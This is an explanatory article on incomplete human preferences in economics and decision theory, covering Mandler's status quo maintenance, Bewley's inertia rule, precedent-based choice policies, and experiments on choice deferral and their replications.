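# Choice deferral, status quo bias and the endowment effect as evidence of incomplete human preferences

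## What incomplete preferences are

In economics and decision theory, a person's preferences are a ranking of the options they might face, such as jobs, holidays or sums of money. Preferences are incomplete when they leave at least one pair of options unranked. Most economic models rule out such gaps by assumption, and this affects how economists interpret ordinary behaviour. People put off hard choices, keep what they already have, and ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Behavioural economists, who study where real choices depart from the textbook model, usually call these patterns biases. Others, including the economist Michael Mandler, interpret them as rational responses to gaps in the ranking.

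### Completeness and transitivity

Economists represent preferences with a relation, written x ≿ y, which means that a person considers x at least as good as y. Any two options are then related in one of four ways. If x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, the person prefers x, and in the reverse case they prefer y. If both hold, the person is indifferent, which means they consider the two exactly equally good. If neither holds, the two options are incomparable for that person.

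Completeness is the assumption that, of any two options, a person finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity is the assumption that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. A person can satisfy either condition and fail the other, although economists often define rationality as the two together, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*.

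Transitivity is more widely accepted than completeness. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe it as a principle shared by most major theories of how people should choose and how they do. Completeness was doubted even by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the axioms of modern expected utility theory in the 1940s. That theory values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two assumed completeness but thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate, as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then developed a parallel theory without the assumption. He asked of options a person can neither rank nor call equal, "Is it rational to force decisions in such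 cases?"

### Telling a gap from a tie

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the person has no preference. Slightly improving one option helps to tell them apart. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose this person, after long thought, prefers neither, and the lawyer's salary then rises by $10 a year. The person prefers law with the extra $10 to law without it, so if law and music had been exactly equal, they would now prefer law to music. It seems odd that $10 should settle the choice, and someone who was torn between the two careers before the raise will very likely still be torn after it. This suggests that the person found the careers incomparable rather than equally good.

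If the person were indifferent between law and music, then, because they prefer improved law to law, transitivity would require them to prefer improved law to music. They do not, so they are not indifferent. Since they also prefer neither career to the other, the two are incomparable. This argument is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Those early versions were about preferences. Raz and later philosophers applied the same steps to value, asking whether one career really is better than another, and much of the dispute since then has been about value.

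One objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, and the person cannot tell. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance: a drinker compares a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea only on which tastes better to them. The drinker may judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. This establishes that ignorance does not explain every such case, though it might still explain careers and other weighty choices. Other philosophers, most influentially John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness: "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. Both objections are stronger against claims about value than against claims about preference, because someone who cannot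 tell which career is better has not, for now, ranked them, even if one is in fact better.

Chang concludes that some of these pairs are comparable after all, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". For the study of choice, the difference is mostly in terminology, and "incomparable" here covers any pair that a person neither ranks nor finds equally good.

A stronger objection is logical. Raleigh observes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument can be run in reverse. If preferences are complete, a person who prefers neither law nor music must be indifferent between them, and also between music and improved law. Yet the same person prefers improved law to law, so transitivity fails. The small-improvement test therefore shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false of this person, and blaming completeness requires a separate reason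 to keep transitivity. The usual practice of using the test to detect incomparability takes that reason for granted.

### A set of utility functions

The standard model of incomplete preferences replaces the single utility function of the textbooks with a set of them, U. The rule is

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

A person prefers x to y only if every function in the set U ranks x at least as high as y. If two functions rank x and y in opposite orders, the options are incomparable. This cannot happen if U contains only one function, so preferences are then complete.

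Suppose law and music differ only in pay and free time. Law pays $60,000 a year and leaves 10 free hours a week, while music pays $50,000 and leaves 15. The person choosing between them holds two views of what free time is worth. On one view, each weekly hour is worth $1,000 a year, and on the other, $3,000. Each exchange rate gives a utility function, which adds the value of the free hours to the pay.

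| Option | Total at $1,000 per hour | Total at $3,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Law ($60,000, 10 hours) | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Music ($50,000, 15 hours) | $65,000 | $95,000 |
| Law with $10 more | $70,010 | $90,010 |
| Law with $5,000 more | $75,000 | $95,000 |

Law is better at the lower rate and music is better at the higher rate, so the person cannot rank the two careers. Adding $10 to the lawyer's salary doesn't change this. Adding $5,000 would make law the preferred career, because it would then be better than music at the lower rate and equal to it at the higher rate. Cutting the lawyer's salary by $5,000 would likewise make music the preferred career. The salary can therefore vary within a $10,000 range without the person being able to rank the careers. Incomplete preferences measured in money in this way are called imprecise preferences.

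The preferences in this example are only slightly incomplete. The person still prefers more pay to less for the same hours, and would give up free time for a large enough raise. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that people with incomplete preferences can judge many trade-offs, but have a range of rates, rather than a single rate, at which they would swap a little of one good for a little of another. Exact indifference is almost absent. Law and music would have to tie at both rates at once, which in this example can happen only if pay and hours are the same in both careers. Mandler concludes that, in general, indifference is seldom a good explanation when people hesitate between different things.

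An analyst who wants a full ranking can always make one by choosing a rate within the band. At $1,500 an hour, law comes out $2,500 ahead, and at $2,500 an hour, music comes out ahead by the same amount. Each rate produces a completion, which is a full ranking that keeps every preference the person has and also ranks the pairs they left unranked. These two completions disagree about whether law or music is better, which is the one choice the person finds hard.

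Cailloux and Destercke note that if a person prefers x to y, Aumann's utility functions give x the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. One such function therefore cannot show where the person's preferences have gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) later proved, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that if someone satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness, and the possible prizes meet mild conditions, a set of utility functions can represent their preferences over gambles exactly, including the gaps.

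Disagreement about the worth of free time is a case of imprecise tastes, the source of incompleteness in Aumann's theory. Incompleteness can also come from imprecise beliefs. In the economist Truman Bewley's model, a person has one utility function but a range of probabilities, and prefers x to y only if x does at least as well under all of them. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't decide between two insurance policies, and who may be unsure how likely illness is or how much risk is tolerable. Information about illness rates would help only with the first uncertainty.

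### Why a choice does not show a preference

A single answer in a forced choice, a task in which people may not abstain or defer, cannot show that someone's preferences are incomplete. A person with no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist will still name one career, and the record will look the same as that of someone who strongly prefers it. Economists who respond to a claimed lack of preference by making the person choose therefore cannot tell from that one choice whether the claim is true.

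Theorists usually define choice in a way that assumes a person selects something from every menu. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) treat this as a separate assumption, which they call decisiveness. An experiment can test it only if people are allowed to decline to choose.

Several forced choices together may suggest that two options are incomparable. Suppose the person picks law over music, then music over law with $10 more, and finally law with $10 more over plain law. If every pick expresses a preference, the preferences form a cycle, which no complete and transitive ranking allows. If law and music are incomparable, the cycle is unsurprising, because the first two picks were arbitrary and only the last expressed a preference. But a lapse of attention could produce the same cycle. Dohmen and Gerasimou count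 six common explanations for why people choose differently when they meet the same options again, including incomplete preferences, noise around a stable ranking, limited attention and deliberate randomising. They then examine a seventh, indifference. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that researchers who read every inconsistency as indifference would find indifference everywhere, and the same warning applies to incompleteness.

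These arguments use "preference" in two senses, and Mandler's work depends on distinguishing them. A psychological preference is a person's judgement about which option would leave them better off, while a revealed preference is a ranking inferred from their choices. Psychological preferences can be incomplete, since a person may have no such judgement about some pairs of options. Revealed preferences from forced choices are complete because the person must pick from every pair, but they can be cyclic, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that, in either sense of preference, a person can violate one of the two classical axioms, completeness and transitivity, without ending up worse off.

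The distinction matters to anyone who acts on behalf of others. Nielsen and Rigotti argue that choices people make without an underlying preference should not count in judgements of their welfare, and are probably poor guides to what they will choose next. A regulator who took the choice of law over music as proof that the person values free time at less than $2,000 an hour would be attributing to them a judgement they never made.

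### The patterns in dispute

Several patterns of behaviour might reveal gaps in people's preferences. Choice deferral is putting off or declining to make a choice even though acceptable options are available. Choice overload is choosing less often, or with less satisfaction, because there are more options. Status quo bias is choosing an option more often because it is the current state or the default. The endowment effect is valuing a thing more, or being less willing to trade it, once one owns it. Researchers often measure it by comparing willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get a thing, with willingness to accept (WTA), the least they would accept to give it up. Loss aversion, which is giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, is the usual explanation for several of these patterns.

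Choice deferral, status quo bias and the endowment effect may reflect missing preferences, or complete preferences that are biased, troublesome to act on or dependent on context. Suppose someone would pay at most $3 for a mug but, as its owner, would not sell it for less than $7. Four explanations fit these prices equally well. The person may be unable to rank the mug against any sum between the two prices, and so keeps whatever they already have. They may be loss averse, so that giving up the mug matters more to them than getting it. They may value the mug at exactly $5 throughout but find any trade a hassle equivalent to losing $2. Or owning the mug may have changed their tastes, giving them one complete ranking before and another after.

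Whether inconsistent choices count as evidence of incomplete preferences can depend on how one defines a preference. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as having a preference only if it stays stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes in presentation. They cite a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the plans, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two plans equally good, and their figures implied that only 12% favoured the full clean-up. On Cailloux and Destercke's definition, such reversals show incompleteness. A behavioural economist could accept the same data and say that people have complete preferences which depend on how one asks. Deciding between these interpretations requires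 evidence of hesitation or gaps in preference beyond the reversal itself.

Theorists who favour incompleteness argue that it requires fewer assumptions. Gerasimou (2015) derives both deferral and status quo bias from one preference relation that does not shift with the person's starting point. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in the journal *Psychological Review*, attributes the endowment effect to caution in carrying out incomplete preferences, whereas most psychologists would attribute it to loss aversion in evaluating the options. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects to letting preferences change with what a person owns, because this treats one person as a set of distinct agents, makes many claims about preferences untestable, and leaves no way to say whether a decision made that person better off. The objection has force, but a similar one applies to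 incompleteness. If two options are incomparable, either choice is consistent with the person's preferences, so incompleteness alone predicts almost nothing about which one the person will take. The theory also needs a rule for what people do when they cannot rank the options.

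## Why keeping the status quo can be rational

A person who cannot rank two options still has to act. Mandler proposes a rule called status quo maintenance, under which people keep what they have unless they can get something they definitely prefer. Mandler argues that this rule protects people from harm, and that anyone who follows it will show the endowment effect and several other patterns that behavioural economists count as errors. The argument begins with economists' reasons for believing in completeness and transitivity.

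### Separate reasons for the two axioms

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts out with A. They would pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and would end up with A again but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of such cases, states the general form: people who violate a supposed requirement of rationality, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation spend money only to end up with what they could have held on to at no cost, despite foreseeing every choice they would be offered. The argument includes this foreknowledge because anyone can lose money through ignorance.

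The money pump works only if the person judges each new option to be better than the one they have, because that judgement is their reason to pay. The argument is therefore about psychological preferences. Someone who had to choose between A and C, and picked C without thinking it better, has no reason to pay to swap A for C.

Another defence of completeness is that a person who faces two options ends up with one of them, even if only by doing nothing. This makes the person's revealed preferences complete, but they may still have no psychological preference between the two options.

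The textbook account of rationality requires the same preferences to be both complete and transitive. Mandler objects that the arguments for these two axioms apply to different kinds of preferences. If preferences are judgements about welfare, money pumps are a reason for them to be transitive, but they need not be complete. Preferences defined as choices are complete, but need not be transitive. Mandler had already stated the conclusion that "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both" in the subtitle of *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001).

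Mandler argues that completeness once had a firmer foundation. Nineteenth-century economists supposed that all goods provide one thing, pleasure, so a person who can measure the pleasure in two options can always rank them. After the Second World War, theorists dropped this psychology but still assumed that people could rank every pair of options. Mandler complains that decision theorists have not explained why a rational person should be able to do so. The comparisons people are assumed to make have also grown. William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of the older theory, imagined people deciding small, self-contained questions, such as how to ration food on a voyage. People in current models have to compare lifetime consumption plans that cover every contingency.

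### How careless trading does harm

People with incomplete preferences can harm themselves even if all the judgements they do make are transitive. Suppose a person prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. They hold A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. They accept because they don't think B is worse. The trader then offers A for B, and they accept for the same reason. They now have A, which they consider worse than the A+ they started with, although neither exchange looked like a mistake when they made it.

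In the choice between law and music, the person could not rank the music job against a law job at any salary between $55,000 and $65,000. If they accept any exchange between options they cannot rank, they could give up a law job at $64,999 for the music job, then give up the music job for a law job at $55,001, and end up working the same hours for $9,998 less. The loss can be almost as large as the range of salaries they cannot rank, and they could lose more if someone then offered them a worse-paid music job and repeated the process.

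Status quo maintenance blocks the first step, because the person who holds A+ does not definitely prefer B and so keeps A+. Following this rule requires no memory or foresight. Mandler describes it as the most obvious way for people to keep their arbitrary choices from undermining goals they can identify, such as having more money.

Choices made under the rule can be intransitive, because they depend on what the person already has.

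| The person holds | The trader offers | The person ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | A+ | B |
| A | A+ | A+ |

An economist who inferred preferences from these choices would record A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, which is the same kind of cycle as in the money pump. Yet no trader can pump this person, because the trader would have to get them to exchange A+ for B and then B for A, and they would refuse both exchanges.

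The rule gives a stronger guarantee when a person holds one thing at a time and each offer would replace it. Nothing they refused will be better than what they end up with. Suppose they refused an option R and finished with F. Every exchange in between was an improvement, so F is at least as good as what they held when they refused R. If R were better than F, it would by transitivity also be better than what they held then, and they would have taken it. So in this setting, a person loses nothing by being unable to rank some of the options.

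Status quo maintenance also produces behaviour that looks like loss aversion. The person in the law job values a weekly free hour at $1,000 a year on one view and $3,000 on the other. They trade only if both views support it, so they will give up an hour for no less than $3,000 and pay no more than $1,000 to gain one. An economist who assumed complete preferences might conclude that losing an hour matters three times as much to this person as gaining one, although neither view gives losses extra weight. Mandler counts loss aversion and the gap between WTA and WTP as consequences of status quo maintenance, and therefore as products of rationality.

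People with incomplete preferences can avoid harm without keeping the status quo. Someone who trades A+ for B can remember A+ and refuse anything worse. Mandler's book also describes people who fall back on the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The trading example therefore supports only the claim that keeping the status quo is one reasonable way to handle an unranked pair. A rational person who shows no status quo bias may still have incomplete preferences.

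### Bewley's rule of inertia

Economists had a version of this rule before Mandler. In the 1980s, Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* removed completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added what he called an inertia assumption. It holds that there is a status quo, which a person gives up only for an alternative they prefer. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

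Suppose someone thinks a candidate's chance of winning an election is between 40% and 60%, and can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins. On average, they would make anywhere from a 10-cent loss to a 10-cent gain, depending on the probability. Under the inertia assumption, they would neither buy the ticket nor sell one at that price. They would buy only below 40 cents and sell only above 60. Someone with a single probability in mind, and no dislike of risk, would want to buy or sell at every price except the one that matches that probability.

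Bewley defends this behaviour by separating two senses of "rational". In the first, a rational person uses reason and the available information to advance their own interests and values as best they can. In the second, everything a person does maximises some preference. Bewley thinks economics needs only the first. A person's preferences then explain only some of their choices. The others may be erratic and even intransitive, but this is not a problem, because the person is not pursuing a goal through them.

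The trading example shows that this tolerance needs a limit. Trading A+ for B, or B for A, goes against no judgement the person has made, but making both trades in turn leaves them with A when they prefer A+. Erratic choices between unranked options can therefore defeat a goal the person has, which gives them a reason for inertia, so we don't have to simply assume it.

Both versions of the rule need a status quo, and many choices have no obvious one, such as when a person who has lost their job chooses between two new ones or a diner orders from a menu. If they can walk away or wait, the status quo is having none of the options, and under the rule they should put off the decision until one option is definitely better than that. The rule does not apply if they have to choose at once.

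### One ranking or several

In Mandler's view, welfare becomes undefined if preferences change with what a person owns. Suppose someone declines to buy a mug for $5, then receives one as a gift and declines to sell it for $5. If ownership changed their preferences, they preferred the $5 before the gift and the mug after it. Not buying the mug was then a mistake by their later preferences but not by their earlier ones, and the theory gives no reason to favour either.

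If the person's preferences are incomplete, so that they cannot rank the mug against any sum between $3 and $7, then neither refusal was a mistake, but selling the mug for $2 would have been. Their preferences are the same before and after the gift, so an adviser could use them to say which trades would make the person better off.

Mandler also complains that such theories are hard to test, as the two exchanges that led from A+ to A illustrate. If preferences may change in any way with ownership, the person may have preferred B while they held A+, and A while they held B, so no sequence of trades could count against the theory. A theory that combines transitive, incomplete preferences with status quo maintenance rules this sequence out, so finding people who trade down in this way would be evidence against it. Mandler concludes that explaining all of a person's choices over time with a single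 set of judgements has predictive power, and that behavioural economics risks becoming unfalsifiable by supposing a separate preference at every decision.

This criticism is more convincing against some behavioural theories than others. A theory that allowed any change of preference would predict nothing, but a model of loss aversion can tie the owner's ranking to the non-owner's by using one set of values and a fixed extra weight on losses. Researchers can estimate that weight from one group of choices and check it against another. The complaint about welfare still applies, because an economist must decide whether the extra weight is part of what is good for the person or a distortion of it.

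The two approaches also differ in what they imply about whether people will continue to favor the status quo. If doing so were a harmful mistake, people might learn to stop. Mandler points out that if preferences are incomplete, the habit is consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear. He adds that if a theory instead lets preferences change with endowments, it is harder to predict when people will switch to a different decision rule, because the theory gives no way to tell whether their current rule is hurting them.

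A person with a complete ranking of their options could also have good reason to favour the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that the bias is sometimes fully rational, partly because it may be rational to favour valuable things that already exist because they exist. Someone who thinks this way may rank an old building above a slightly better replacement and still have a complete ranking of all the buildings they could have. Someone who follows Mandler's rule would instead take whatever they judged to be better. The fact that status quo bias can be rational therefore does not show that it comes from incomplete preferences.

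### Where the rule misses a gain

The earlier guarantee was for people who hold one thing at a time. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, found that status quo maintenance is safe in simple settings like this but can fail in more complex ones, as a case with two goods shows.

Suppose every good has a score between 0 and 1 on each of two attributes, such as the comfort and reliability of a car. A person prefers one good to another only if it scores higher on both. They own two goods, x and z. Someone offers them y in exchange for x, and later w in exchange for z.

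| Good | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| x (owned) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| z (owned) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| y (offered for x) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| w (offered for z) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The good y is better than x on the first attribute and worse on the second, so the person cannot rank them and keeps x. The good w is worse than z on the first attribute and better on the second, so the person keeps z as well. Accepting both offers would have given them y and w, which is clearly a better pair than x and z because y beats z on both attributes and w beats x on both. By following the rule, the person has passed up a gain that they would have recognised if they had seen the two pairs side by side.

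The earlier proof does not cover this case because nobody offered to swap the person's x and z directly for y and w. They could get y and w only by first accepting y and z, which they could not rank against x and z. Two steps between unranked options lead to something better here, whereas in the trades from A+ to B to A they led to something worse.

A missed gain is less serious in one respect than the loss in the original example, because a person who follows the rule never finishes with less than they started with. Every trade they make improves one of their goods and leaves the other unchanged. But economists normally treat a forgone gain as a cost, and by that standard the rule can do harm. How much this counts against the person's preferences depends on what they knew. If they knew that both offers were coming, they could have compared whole plans, seen that "accept both" beats "refuse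 both", and done better without ranking x against y. If the second offer was a surprise, their ignorance is at least partly to blame for the missed gain.

### Deciding by precedent

*Choices without preferences*, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, separates two questions that the standard theory of rational choice treats as one. The first, which belongs to preference theory, is which judgements about the options a rational person may hold. The second, which belongs to what they call implementation theory, is how the person should act when those judgements do not settle the choice. The second question hardly arises for someone with complete preferences, who just takes the best option, but someone with incomplete preferences needs a policy for choosing.

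Keeping the status quo is a conservative policy. Sher and colleagues also describe "coherently arbitrary" policies, in which a person first chooses arbitrarily and then sticks to that choice. They connect this to a known pattern in which people's first valuation of an unfamiliar thing is arbitrary but later ones are consistent with it. They analyze the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it, in the same way. The division also underlies their account of the endowment effect as caution in acting on preferences, which they test with mug prices.

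Following one's own precedents works well in the case of the two goods. Suppose the person refuses to give up x for y, and from then on treats x as at least as good as y. They already prefer w to x and y to z, so they must now rank w above z and accept w in exchange for z. They finish with x and w, which is at least as good as y and w, the pair they would have had by accepting both offers. Precedents also prevent the loss in the original example. A person who traded A+ for B has ranked B at least as high as A+, and therefore above A, so they refuse to trade B for A.

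The cost is that the person has to remember their past choices and work out what follows from them. Sher and colleagues ran computer simulations to see how much this matters. Each simulated trader held two goods with random scores on two attributes, and ranked goods in the way just described. In each of 50 periods, the trader could exchange one of the two for a new, randomly drawn good. The simulation compared traders in pairs that had the same preferences and received the same offers, but used different policies when preferences did not decide:

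- Under the random policy, the trader accepted or refused by chance.
- Under status quo maintenance, the trader refused.
- Under the precedent policy, the trader followed past choices and their implications, and chose by chance when these did not settle the matter.

The researchers ran each comparison a million times and counted how often one trader's pair of goods was definitely better than the other's. They used this count because incomplete preferences give no single score for how well a trader has done.

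When traders never forgot a precedent, the precedent policy often beat random choice and never lost to it. Status quo maintenance also often beat random choice, and lost to it in only 0.24% of runs. The precedent policy beat status quo maintenance in only 0.34% of runs and never lost to it. The researchers presume that these wins came from the kind of missed gain Mandler had identified.

Forgetting reversed this advantage. When each precedent had a 1% chance of disappearing in every period, status quo maintenance began to beat the precedent policy in some runs. At 10%, status quo maintenance had a much larger lead, and the precedent policy lost much of its own lead over random choice. People forget, and status quo maintenance requires no memory, so the results give a practical reason to prefer this simpler rule.

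Sher and colleagues suggest that a person might combine the strengths of both. A trader who refuses unranked offers unless a precedent requires acceptance copes better with forgetting than one who decides such offers at random. People could also store precedents more simply, by remembering only the two ends of a range. In the career example, a person who takes law over music could from then on treat a free hour as worth at most $2,000, the rate at which the two careers tie. Their working range would shrink from $1,000–$3,000 to $1,000–$2,000, and later choices would narrow it further.

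These simulations do not show how often real people miss gains by keeping what they have, because the goods and offers were random. The count also ignores the size of each win. The researchers warn that combining the comparisons can mislead, because one policy may often beat a second, and the second a third, while the first never beats the third.

### Whether unranked trades also lead upward

Keeping the status quo seems sensible because a series of trades between options a person does not rank can leave them with something worse. One objection is that such a series can just as easily leave them with something better. Someone who holds A could trade it for B, and then trade B for A+, an improved version of A. If such series lead to gains as often as losses, the risk of loss does not explain why people should avoid these trades.

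The objection leaves out the fact that status quo maintenance allows improvements. Suppose the person holds A and is offered B, then A+. Under the rule, they refuse B and accept A+. If they instead tossed a coin whenever they could not rank an offer against what they held, they would finish with A+ three-quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time. Now suppose they hold A+ and are offered B, then A. The rule has them keep A+, whereas tossing a coin would leave them with A a quarter of the time. The rule therefore prevents the decline from A+ to A through B without preventing the improvement from A to A+, because the person can make that exchange directly.

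That reply fails if the better good, A+, is available only to people who have already made the unranked trade. The owner of A+ might be willing to exchange it for B but not for A. Then someone who refuses to swap A for B never gets A+. Similarly, in the two-good case, anyone who refuses the first exchange can't get the better pair. So unranked trades can lead to gains that people miss by keeping the status quo, and how much this matters depends on how often such opportunities arise.

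In the simulations, random trading beat status quo maintenance in only about one run in 400. This is fair evidence against the claim that the paths up and down are equally important. But what the trader already held affected the offers only by determining which of the two goods the trader would have to give up. Status quo maintenance would probably do worse in a barter market, where people must often accept one thing to get another.

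Caution can also be rational because offers are not random. The person proposing a trade is often more experienced and chooses which trades to propose, so the unranked trades that reach someone may be worse than average. This is a good reason to be wary of a stranger with a deal, but a weak one in a shop with fixed prices, where the customer decides what to buy and the shopkeeper makes the same offer to everyone. Trading also takes effort, and a trade that goes wrong can be embarrassing. Considerations like these explain why people keep what they have, but they do not serve Mandler's purposes because they apply equally to people with complete preferences. Someone who finds trading a nuisance will pass up a small improvement as well as an unranked exchange, so their reluctance is not evidence of gaps in their ranking.

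Experimenters could separate some of these explanations by changing which option requires action. Suppose an experimenter gives people mugs and announces that each mug will be exchanged for a pen unless its owner objects. Someone who follows status quo maintenance, and regards the mug as the status quo, would object unless they preferred the pen. Someone who only avoids taking action would let the exchange go ahead. This test would not distinguish incomplete preferences from loss aversion, since a loss-averse owner would also object.

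*Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay by a writer who had earlier defended incomplete preferences as harmless, presents a more demanding version of the objection. It argues that anyone with such preferences could do better, even by their own original judgements, by committing in advance to a more complete ranking. For example, suppose the person with two views of free time will receive one of two offers, with equal chances: five more free hours a week for $6,000 less a year, or five fewer hours for $14,000 more.

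| | Value at $1,000 per hour | Value at $3,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five more hours, $6,000 less | −$1,000 | +$9,000 |
| Five fewer hours, $14,000 more | +$9,000 | −$1,000 |
| Average of the two | +$4,000 | +$4,000 |

Each offer is worth accepting on only one of the two views, so under status quo maintenance the person refuses whichever one arrives. Before the person knows which offer will arrive, however, committing to accept it has an average gain of $4,000 on either view. One way to commit is to adopt a single rate for all such decisions, anywhere between $1,200 and $2,800 an hour, because both offers are worth accepting at any rate in that range.

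The argument depends on conditions that people often do not meet. They would need some idea of which offers are likely, and would have to keep to the commitment even when an offer arrived that one of their views opposed. Where those conditions hold, the argument weakens the case for status quo maintenance, because the person can expect to do better by acting on a full ranking. It does not show that their judgements must be complete. The person can use $2,000 an hour as a working rate without believing that an hour is worth exactly that, and could just as well have used $1,500. An observer could not then distinguish their choices from those of someone with complete preferences.

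## Experiments on deferring a choice and on choice overload

People who cannot rank two options may put off choosing between them. To study this, researchers let people decline to choose, for example by waiting, looking for more options or keeping some money, and vary the other options available. If people defer because they cannot rank the options, they should defer more often when each option has its own advantage than when one is better in every respect.

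### Conflict and dominance

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice Under Conflict*, contrasted this idea with value maximisation, the principle that each option has a value for a person and that the person chooses the option with the highest value. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes their two experiments with real rewards.

In the gamble experiment, people read a list of 12 gambles and were then offered two. They could pick one, or pay $1 to add a third gamble drawn at random from the list. They then played their chosen gamble for real money.

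| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 65% | $15 | $9.75 |
| y | 30% | $35 | $10.50 |
| x′ | 65% | $14 | $9.10 |

Half the participants saw gambles x and y, which created a conflict because one offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. The other half saw x and x′, where x was dominant, meaning plainly better. Participants paid for another gamble 64% of the time in the conflict condition and 40% of the time in the dominance condition.

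Value maximisation implies that the conflict group should have paid no more often than the dominance group. Paying $1 is worthwhile only if a third gamble is likely enough to beat the best one a person already has. Both groups had x, so the conflict group's best gamble was at least as good as the dominance group's, and a third gamble could add no more to it.

In the pen experiment, 80 students filled in a questionnaire for $1.50. The experimenters then offered half of them a metal Zebra pen in place of the money, and 25% kept the money. The other students could trade the money for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens, and 53% kept the money. Each prize normally cost just over $2. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least 28% of students would have taken the Zebra when it was the only prize but kept the money when the Pilot pens were also on offer.

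A student who values the Zebra above $1.50 still does when the Pilot pens are added. The student might switch to the Pilot pens, but has no reason to choose the money instead. Economists use the term regularity for the general condition that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. This condition assumes that the new option carries no information about the others. A second prize could conceivably have made students doubt that the Zebra was a good deal, though they already knew its usual price.

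Shafir also describes a study of neurologists and neurosurgeons, who had to decide which patient should have surgery first. When the patients were a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% chose the man. When the patients also included a second woman in her early fifties, very similar to the first, 58% chose him. This result violates regularity too, but incomparability explains it poorly. The two women were so alike that the doctors may have found their claims equal and disliked favouring one over the other. Difficulty in justifying a choice can therefore come from a near-tie as well as from incomplete preferences.

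### Which rule predicts deferral

Neither incomplete preferences alone nor Mandler's rule of status quo maintenance predicts the pen result. Under that rule, a student who definitely prefers the Zebra to $1.50 would give up the money for it. If the Pilot pens were also offered, the student might be unsure which prize to take, but would still prefer either one to the cash.

A stricter rule does predict the result. In one of the models in Gerasimou's *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2016), a person chooses an option only if they find it at least as good as every other option on offer, and otherwise defers. They take the Zebra when it is offered alone, take neither prize if they cannot rank the two, and take x over x′ because x is better. Gerasimou illustrates the rule with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive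 encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there.

This rule fits the data, but it is harder to defend as rational. The student who prefers either pen to the money but keeps the money ends up worse off by their own judgement, which is the kind of harm that keeping the status quo is supposed to prevent. Gerasimou accepts that deferring can be worse than taking any of the options, and suggests that people may do it to avoid the regret and self-blame of choosing wrongly. Whether the person is rational depends partly on whether the theorist counts doing nothing as an option. Their choices among the prizes are consistent, because they never take one prize when they prefer another. But if "no prize" is also an option, they take nothing when the Zebra is available, despite preferring the Zebra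 to nothing.

Deferral is easier to defend when it keeps the options open. In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017) analyse a person who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open". They find that even slight indecisiveness then makes the person value flexibility. Schelling could go back to the bookshop, and people in the gamble experiment kept both gambles as options when they paid for a third. The students who kept their $1.50, however, apparently gave up the pens for good. If that result is sound, it is better evidence that people have gaps in their preferences than that they handle those gaps well.

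### Larger replications

Later experiments make it doubtful that the result is sound. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, went back over published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. That is an average of nearly 670 per study, against 80 in the pen experiment. Some of the replications repeated an earlier procedure, and others tested the same idea in a new way. They covered three comparisons:

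- two options that involve a trade-off, against a single option;
- two options that involve a trade-off, against two where one dominates;
- difficult trade-offs, against easier ones.

Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. They say more research is needed to show a robust link between experimenters' attempts to create conflict and people's tendency to defer. The 1992 percentages are therefore weak evidence on their own.

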